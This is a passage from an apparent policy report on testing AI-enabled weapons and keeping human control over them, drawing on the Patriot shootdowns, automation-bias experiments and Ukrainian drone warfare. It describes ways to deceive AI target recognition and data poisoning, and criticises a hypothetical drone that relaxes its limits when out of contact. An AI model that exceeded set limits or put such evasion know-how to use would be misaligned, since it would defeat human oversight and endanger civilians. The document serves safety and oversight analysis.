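Simulation lets testers run many more trials. They can fly the munition past a million virtual vans overnight, and include school buses and crowds without endangering anyone. They can also replay a failure exactly and change one detail at a time to find the cause. The American manual encourages testers to connect real equipment and human operators to simulated surroundings, which lets them examine how a crew handles a failing weapon.

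But a million error-free simulated runs show only that the error rate is very low in the simulator. Suppose the designers leave out the glare from wet roads, which affects one real encounter in fifty, and the munition attacks the vehicle in 10% of those cases. Glare adds 0.2 percentage points to the real error rate, which is twice the permitted maximum, and more runs in the same simulator will not reveal it.

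Field trials can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with things that happen on every flight, such as the distance at which the sensor first detects a vehicle or how the sensor's readings change during the approach. Comparing rare errors directly would not work, because with a true error rate of 0.2%, 200 field trials have only a one in three chance of producing even one mistake. The testers should write down the simulator's predictions before the flights. If it predicts detection at two kilometres and the real sensor first detects the vehicle at 800 metres, nobody should trust its estimate of a one-in-a-thousand error.

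### Conditions the tests left out

Even an honest, well-designed test can mislead because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an example in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

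That test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it is unclear which caused the trouble. The program's false confidence is more worrying, because an operator might reasonably have distrusted it if it had reported uncertainty in such strange conditions.

Varied training data does not entirely solve the problem. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a hypothetical weapon that is trained on data from many climates but validated in the field only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep tuning it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. This argument is based on the known brittleness of AI rather than a trial result, but it gives testers a good reason to keep some locations, as well as some data, out of the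 tuning process.

There is little published evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how AI weapons recognise targets, and much of the recent argument relies on civilian experience. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and latent failures, which stay hidden until particular circumstances expose them. The comparison is imperfect, since a car has to handle every junction on its route while a weapon may have one narrow task. But developers can gather evidence from cars on public roads every day, and most cars don't face deliberate attempts to make them crash.

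Users can also cause a distribution shift by using a weapon for a new purpose. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People made that adjustment and could judge whether it was working. If a commander sends an autonomous munition approved for use against radars in the desert to search for radars in a port, the software has to adjust without human help, and the desert trials do little to predict how it will behave.

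This bears on a question raised in the Lieber Institute article, whether good test results are a sufficient legal basis for using a system whose method nobody can explain. They may be sufficient where the conditions of use closely match the tests. Outside those conditions, the reviewer needs another reason to expect the same behaviour, usually knowledge of how the system works. An engineer who knows that a seeker responds only to certain radio frequencies can predict that snow on the ground will have little effect, but would have to test an opaque image classifier in snow to find out.

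### Deliberate deception

An enemy will look for the conditions that the testers left out. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers on a Pentagon research project spent six days training a detection system on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day they placed the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed up as a fir tree.

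The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the Marines approached that way. In this case the system failed to detect people, but deception can also make a system engage the wrong target. An enemy who learns what a munition is designed to detect could attach a cheap radio transmitter to a civilian lorry, or park real radars among vehicles that resemble them.

The trial also shows why an error rate is a poor measure of resistance to deception. The rate is an average over the situations a weapon happens to encounter, but an enemy can choose the situation. Even if only one trick in a thousand works, an enemy who finds it can use it everywhere. Eight Marines with a cardboard box were enough to expose a serious weakness, but testers can't prove that there isn't another one, however many tricks fail.

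Adversarial trials are most informative when the attackers know how the system works and have time to experiment. The American manual requires tests of evasion, in which an enemy disguises something so that the software misreads it, and of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data the software learns from. It also covers attempts to extract information from a system by querying it. Testers should report how long the attackers had and what they knew, so that a reviewer can judge the strength of the evidence. If the attackers found nothing but had only two afternoons, the evidence is weak.

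### Learning and software updates

A system that keeps learning after deployment can come to differ from the one that passed the tests. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes such a system's test results as only a snapshot. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first, but it could become a serious problem when the vehicle reaches a brown field.

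The same guidebook warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces most of what the system learned originally. Knowledge of rare situations is especially at risk. For example, a munition that spends months seeing tanks and hardly ever sees an ambulance might get better at recognising tanks while losing its ability to recognise ambulances. Its average score would still improve, because ambulances are a tiny share of what it sees.

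The simplest precaution is to freeze the software before each mission and let it learn only in the laboratory. That turns continuous learning into a series of updates, which testers can examine one by one. The ICRC says states must carry out a new legal review whenever a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. But Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so reviewers may still be examining one version when the next replaces it. An army that updated its munition monthly and required 2,995 new trials without a failure each time would have to run about 100 trials a day.

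Testers can reduce this burden without giving up the evidence. If the developers keep the targeting software separate from the rest and can show that an update changed only the radio, most of the earlier results on target recognition still apply. When the targeting software has changed, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case where they disagree. If the versions agree on all 50,000 independent encounters, testers can be 95% confident that the two would disagree in fewer than about 0.006% of similar encounters.

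This method can miss problems. The two versions may share a mistake, and recordings cannot show what would happen if the new version flew a different route and its sensors picked up different things. A few real flights are still necessary. Testers also have to refresh the recordings, because developers will gradually learn which cases are in them.

### American and British guidance

American guidance on testing AI is detailed and mostly sensible. Besides requiring secret test data, the Department of Defense manual tells programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Under the manual, testers should also measure how closely their data match the real operating environment, and support a return to an earlier version of the software if the new one misbehaves. A programme that did all this would produce much of the evidence a legal reviewer needs.

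The manual has gaps in what it covers and how strictly it must be followed. As issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them were not mature. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons in any case. The manual sets no minimum number of trials, and the two guidebooks are only advice. The guidebook on autonomous systems does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, but the broader guidebook on AI can apply to them.

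British guidance is less specific about how to test systems. Under JSP 936, the defence ministry expects teams to verify and validate each system throughout its life, and makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations apply the ministry's AI principles. This helps to identify who accepted a risk. But project teams choose most of the tests, so two teams could follow the directive and produce evidence of very different strength. Britain also has no close equivalent of the Pentagon's operational test office, which by law reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense.

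Congress created that office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to it in a memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He argued that redundant and non-essential work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

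The team-by-team table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, 30 just afterwards and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit for a larger fall, from 126 posts to 30. On either count, the testing office lost most of its civilian posts within weeks and has regained only some of them. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173.

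GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that they had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The audit does not identify a case where this happened. However, an office that is too small to look closely will also find fewer faults, so the lack of known failures is not very reassuring.

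The effect on AI may be greater than the totals suggest. Testing AI requires specialists, and programmes that this office oversees need its approval to depart from the American manual's procedures. Many newer systems may also fall outside its oversight. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a separate office responsible for the ethical use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026.

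The test office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). These reports were unclassified summaries of whether major weapons worked. Without them, the public and allies considering an American weapon have to rely more on the manufacturer and the military service that bought it.

### What a reviewer should refuse to accept

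A legal reviewer rarely has the time or equipment to repeat the tests, but can refuse to count certain things as evidence:

- An accuracy figure that comes without the number of civilian and military objects in the test. The software with 98.9% accuracy picked more civilian vehicles than radars.
- A clean run without a record of every other run. If a munition has a 3% error rate and its maker repeats a series of 100 trials twenty times, there is a 62% chance that at least one series will be perfect.
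- Results from data the developers had already seen, or from an earlier version of the targeting software without a comparison between the versions.
- Simulated results that nobody has compared with real flights.
- The software's own confidence. In Simpson's example it was 90% when the program was right about a quarter of the time.
- The claim that a weapon is "combat-proven". Armies at war seldom find out everything their munitions hit, and they almost never count the civilian vehicles a munition correctly ignored, so nobody can calculate an error rate.
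- A plausible explanation that nobody has tested. Developers may believe that their software recognises a tank by its turret, but they should cover the turret and see what happens.

A reviewer who finds the evidence too weak for general use can still approve a weapon for limited use. Suppose a munition has completed 299 independent passes without a mistake, all in dry weather and daylight. This supports an error rate below 1% in those conditions. If the ceiling is also 1% per mission, each mission can again involve only one civilian vehicle. The reviewer could therefore approve dry, daylight missions over a stretch of desert, but almost none near a road.

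The army could then widen the conditions as it gathers more evidence. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend this kind of gradual fielding, within clearly defined limits and after rigorous tests. This is sensible as long as the early missions take place where a mistake would do little harm, because those missions are still partly tests and they put the people living in the search area at risk.

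## Giving people real control over the use of force

However well an army tests a weapon, the weapon will eventually encounter a situation the tests didn't cover. Lives may then depend on someone noticing in time and being able to intervene. Armed forces usually assign someone to this job, but it is harder to make sure that person can do it.

### What a person needs

To control an attack, a person has to know how the system behaves and what is happening around it, and have enough time to use that knowledge. He also needs a working means of stopping the attack and the authority to refuse without risking his career. An operator with a reliable abort button but no information about the surrounding airspace doesn't know when to press it. An operator who sees a mistake may still approve the attack if his commander expects him to approve everything.

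*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that definitions of human control tend to share: trained and well-informed operators, a means of intervening with enough time to use it, a tested and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. The list omits the authority to refuse, and the other elements are worth little without it.

People can exercise control long before anyone fires:

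| | Design | Mission planning | Activation | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Engineers make the display show the system's mode and its reasons for classifying an object | Planners find out which friendly and civilian traffic resembles a target | The commander checks that the plan's assumptions still hold | The operator consults a source other than the weapon's own sensor |
| **Time** | Engineers choose a sensor that gives earlier warning | Planners assign enough operators for the expected number of targets | The commander waits until the situation is clear | The operator delays firing while there is still doubt |
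| **Power to stop** | Engineers build in an abort control and a shutdown that works without radio | Planners arrange a backup link to headquarters | The commander leaves automatic mode off | The operator withholds fire or aborts a missile in flight |
| **Authority to refuse** | Testers can block the release of unsafe software | Lawyers can remove a target from the plan | The commander can decline to use the weapon | The rules protect an operator who holds fire in good faith |

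An engineer's design decisions affect every later attack, but the engineer makes them without knowing where those attacks will happen. The operator has the latest information but may have only seconds to use it. If the operator will have little time, people therefore need to exercise more control over the weapon at the earlier stages.

### How much time there is

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 45 kilometres away, heading for the ship at 900 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile, so a person has 25 seconds to decide whether to fire. If five missiles arrive together, an operator who has to approve every shot alone has 5 seconds per missile.

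For *n* threats flying at speed *v* and detected at distance *d*, the time for each decision is (*d*/*v* − 25)/*n* seconds. The table uses the same 25-second allowance for tracking and the interceptor's flight.

| Threat | Time until arrival | Time for people to decide | Time for each of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 27 km** | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| **Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 45 km** | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
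| **Missile at 900 m/s, detected at 90 km** | 100 seconds | 75 seconds | 15 seconds |
| **Propeller drone at 50 m/s, detected at 45 km** | 15 minutes | 14 minutes 35 seconds | 2 minutes 55 seconds |

Whether 5 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. Pressing a button takes about a second. But suppose he needs 20 seconds to read the track, check it against a list of friendly flights and decide. He can approve a shot at one missile with 5 seconds to spare, but two missiles would take him 40 seconds. To judge each of five missiles, he would need 125 seconds of warning, so the radar would have to detect them 112.5 kilometres away. Five operators could share the work, but if they all relied on the same radar picture, they might all make the same mistake.

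Even 25 seconds is optimistic, because an interceptor launched at the last moment would meet the missile at the ship. If the crew want to destroy the missile at least 9 kilometres away, they lose another 10 seconds. If they want time to fire a second interceptor in case the first misses, they lose 15. In either case, the operator no longer has his 20 seconds, even for a single missile.

An operator can therefore realistically approve each shot against slow drones, and against a single fast missile if the radar detects it early enough. For five fast missiles at 45 kilometres, he can still make a single judgement to approve the defence against the whole raid. He would have to check whether the tracks are coming from the enemy's direction at missile speed, and whether any friendly aircraft are due. At 27 kilometres he doesn't have time even for that, so people can control the gun only through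 limits they set beforehand, such as the sector it covers, the minimum speed of a target, and the hours when automatic mode is on.

The operator needs just as long to decide against a shot as to decide in favour of it, so replacing his approval with a veto doesn't gain him any time. If he runs out of time, the ship fires, whereas it would hold fire if it needed his approval. Firing by default is much harder to defend if some of the targets might be aircraft with people inside.

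In missile defence, the attacker determines how quickly the defenders must act. Commanders working through a list of buildings to bomb, as in Gaza and Iran, mostly set their own pace, so when they are short of time, it is usually because they chose to move quickly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within about a week and a half, killing three airmen. In the first case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, more than twice as long as the operator in the example.

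The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into that case. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The pilot and navigator, named as Kevin Main and David Williams in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, died instantly.

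The inquiry found a long chain of causes:

- Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria that covered the many types available worldwide, and these were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown any warning. The airmen could have followed a procedure for IFF failure only if they had known about it.
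- The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

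If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had some time to think and could have held fire, but nothing on their display gave them a reason to doubt the system's classification. A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have saved the aircraft because, according to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves.

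*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second, stranger shootdown from the perspective of an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only for the batteries under him to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Hawley believes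 the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

A log of this incident would show a human order just before the launch. That order might seem to meet Article 36's demand that a person start each attack by a positive act. But the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the safeguard would cause his order for a routine preparation to start an attack.

The army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Based on the published facts, I think the criticism is fair, because the crew had acted as the army had trained them to.

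The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged its missile defence a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriot had misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, its crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of their alarms would have been false. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

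The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked its radar onto an F-16 on 24 March.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission from a distant headquarters, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events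 didn't go as scripted. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if it is officially classified otherwise.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

The Patriot crews' trust in their system is an example of automation bias, but two accidents are too few to show how common the bias is. Experiments can measure it more directly, though usually with participants who are in no danger.

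The largest such study on a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

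In most rounds, a supposed team-mate then offered a second opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team-mate was an AI or a human analyst, whether its extensive testing was complete or still under way, and whether its advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course for operators could do more harm than good.

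These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Changing an answer was sensible when the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to doubt their own judgement.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

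| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong** | 8% | 18% |
| **Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row measures automation bias better than the second, which includes trials where the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The last row is less reliable than it looks, because its number of trials is about what we would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may therefore come from people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

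The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly completed its testing (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), while this made little difference to the public. An army should want this kind of trust, but it is uncertain how much of the difference between the groups is due to military training. The cadets were better at the task, they came from one country rather than nine, and they took part three years later, when AI was much more familiar. They were also students answering a 12-minute survey, under no real threat.

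The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine failed to flag it. These errors matter a great deal for decision-support software because analysts may never look at what the program did not flag.

More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program gets one recommendation in 100 wrong and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so an error gets through in one recommendation in 500. If engineers halve the program's error rate but the operators relax and catch only 20% of the errors, one gets through in every 250 recommendations, twice as many as before.

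Too little trust in a system can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling operators to be more sceptical would therefore be poor advice on its own, because they need to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

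### Competing accounts of meaningful control

Philosophers and military researchers disagree about where this control should lie. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, neither of which requires anyone to be present at the moment of attack. The "tracking" condition is that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people responsible for it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition is that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

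The Tornado case fails the tracking condition. The commanders' reason for using Patriot was to protect their forces from missiles, but the system responded to a flight profile and a missing IFF reply, which also fitted a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter. Tracing is also doubtful, because the people who chose the broad criteria were probably not the people who relied on them, and it isn't clear that anyone understood how the criteria would work in crowded skies.

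This account is useful for finding failures of control that began years before an attack. It is less useful to a commander who has to decide whether a weapon tracks his reasons closely enough, because the conditions do not define "closely enough".

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini offered more definite rules in 2021. They want people to catch the machine's mistakes, answer for the results, and make the moral decisions about life and death. To specify how, they adapted five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

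1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person can override it.
5. Software attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Only the first two levels would be allowed by default. States could agree on exceptions that depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, and level 3 for targets that planners have already chosen. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the area and time were so narrow that the user was in effect choosing the target. The original Harpy, which searches for hours and attacks without confirmation, would not meet that condition.

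This model suits situations where time is short, since it lets an operator veto shots when there is no time to approve each one. Its main weakness is that its levels are defined by who has to act, with little attention to whether that person knows enough. By the British inquiry's account, the Tornado was shot down at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that operators also need training and understandable information, but much of the operator's control then depends on that requirement rather than on the levels. Their exceptions also depend on international agreement, which governments at the CCW have found hard to reach on much simpler points.

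Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", a term Kate Devitt introduced in 2023 for a somewhat different idea. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and relies on a radio link the enemy can jam. Their alternative borrows from "mission command", in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and what limits to respect, then let them work out how.

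One example is a fictional vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once he hears about it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

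The decision is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose an armed drone with orders to stay inside a search area loses contact and predicts that its commander would want it to follow a truck a little way outside. If the drone can relax that limit whenever the radio fails, the limit gives no protection when people most need it.

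Human command could still work for weapons if commanders separated preferences from hard limits. A drone might choose its own height and route, but never its own target types or boundaries, and it would stop attacking if it reached a limit while out of contact. This arrangement is close to the conditions of use that commanders can already set. Machines would still differ from subordinates, because a lieutenant who exceeds his orders can face a court martial and a machine cannot. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge this difference when they say that mutual trust does not apply to machines.

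These accounts are more compatible than the papers suggest. Tracking and tracing are most useful to designers and planners, the graded levels to people writing rules for engagements, and human command to officers who expect to lose contact. None of them removes the need to check whether a particular person has the knowledge, time, power and authority to intervene.

### Can control be scored?

A single score would make weapons easy to compare and give reviewers a clear pass mark. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for software that attacks computer networks. It rates each system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and takes a weighted average. The ability to override the system counts for 30%, understanding and predicting its behaviour for 25% each, and time to intervene and later auditing for 10% each.

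The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, reaching 0.875 at an 85% chance. A system that gives people no time to intervene, but is perfect on every other dimension, would score 0.90 and pass. Nayak and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system passes despite a weak override score of 0.60. They therefore require a separate check of each dimension, but after that check the total score adds very little.

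The weights are also arbitrary. The paper calls them illustrative and reports finding no published survey of experts that would supply them. Small changes can reverse a comparison:

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding and prediction** | 0.9 each | 0.5 each |
| **Override** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Time and audit** | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| **Score with the paper's weights** | 0.64 | 0.62 |
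| **Score with override at 40%, understanding and prediction at 20% each** | 0.58 | 0.66 |

No experiment could settle which weights are right, because how much predictability should compensate for a poor override depends on the mission. Nayak and colleagues show that their ranking of a well-governed hypothetical system above eleven real cyber operations holds under any choice of weights, but the hypothetical system is better on every dimension, so ranking it first doesn't require weights.

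A more basic problem with adding the scores is that an override is useless without time to use it, so a high score for one cannot make up for a zero for the other. A reviewer would do better to set a separate minimum for each component, in concrete units. For example, operators might need at least 20 seconds for each decision in 95% of engagements, and a stop command might have to work within 2 seconds.

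### Telling real control from a formality

Hawley complains that American forces have long claimed "positive human control" of air defence systems when this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. Inspectors visiting such a unit will find the required operator at the console, so they have to check what that operator can do.

- He can compare the number of refusals with the system's error rate. If software is wrong once in 100 recommendations and operators have approved 1,000 in a row, they have probably approved about ten mistakes. If it is wrong once in 10,000, the same record is unremarkable.
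- He can slip false alarms into an exercise without warning the crew. If they catch all 20, he can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. If they catch 18 in announced drills and 5 in unannounced ones, the drills are no evidence of control.
- He can look at how long each approval took. If difficult cases took no longer than easy ones, or operators approved strikes faster than they could have opened the supporting images, they were probably not judging anything.
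- He can ask what the operator could see that did not come from the weapon itself. The Tornado crew had almost nothing.
- He can ask operators which mode the system is in and what it will do after the next command. This question might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18.
- He can order a stop at an awkward moment, with the main radio link switched off, and time how long the system takes to obey.

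Authority to refuse is the hardest component to inspect, because the written rules nearly always grant it. The inspector should ask for the last few cases in which an operator held fire or rejected a target, and what happened to the operator afterwards. If a superior overruled the operator without looking at the evidence, or the operator soon moved to a worse job, colleagues will have noticed. The inspector should also ask how the unit judges its crews. A unit that records every delay as a failure and never records a wrong approval is teaching its operators to approve strikes.

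## Where the safeguards give way in combat

A crew that passes every peacetime inspection can still lose control of its weapons in the first week of a war. An enemy will jam a radio for months, far longer than the ten minutes an inspector may switch it off, and a headquarters at war may demand more decisions in a day than an exercise does in a year. Safeguards fail mainly because of jamming, the volume of targets, adaptation by the enemy, and interaction between systems that nobody tested together. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide plenty of evidence of these problems, though much of it comes from governments and soldiers with a stake in the conflicts.

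### Jamming and terminal guidance

The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine usually carry a camera, and a pilot several kilometres away steers by the picture. The picture and the pilot's commands travel by radio. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, so the pilot tends to lose contact with the drone over the last few hundred metres, when he most needs to see what he is about to hit.

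Terminal guidance is the usual answer to a lost signal. The pilot marks a target on his screen, and software then follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the target moves or the signal disappears. The pilot still chooses the target and loses only the chance to change his mind during the final approach, which takes about 11 seconds for a drone covering the last 300 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

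The military benefit of AI is large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in a 2025 report that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs six or seven drones per hit without the software and one or two with it. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, reach success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. The outlet is backed by the Ukrainian state and gives no figure for interceptors without AI.

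A hit rate also leaves out what happens when a drone misses. If three in four drones reach the marked vehicle, the fourth may have landed in a field or hit someone's home.

News reports tend to call all of these weapons "AI drones", although the software may do any of three quite different jobs:

| Job | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image navigation** | Compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground to work out where the drone is | People, before launch | On Russia's long-range Geran drones |
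| **Terminal guidance** | Follows an object that the pilot has marked | The pilot, seconds before impact | Widespread on both sides |
| **Target selection** | Looks for objects of a type it has learned to recognise, and attacks one | The software | Tests by both sides, and Russian attacks on cities |

Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous weapons, traces image navigation to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s. The image-navigation unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A circuit board the size of a credit card can now do the same work, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts its price at about $100. Adding target selection requires a somewhat better computer, but the Molfar study argues that no technical obstacle remains.

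### Drones that choose their own targets

By early December 2026, there was good evidence that Russia had used drones with target-selection software against Ukrainian cities, and one uncorroborated account of Ukrainian drones killing soldiers without human supervision.

The best evidence about Russia comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the strike. Ukrainian investigators found that drones of this kind carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six were flying together, and none was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code indicating which types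 of object the software was trained to attack.

They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank.

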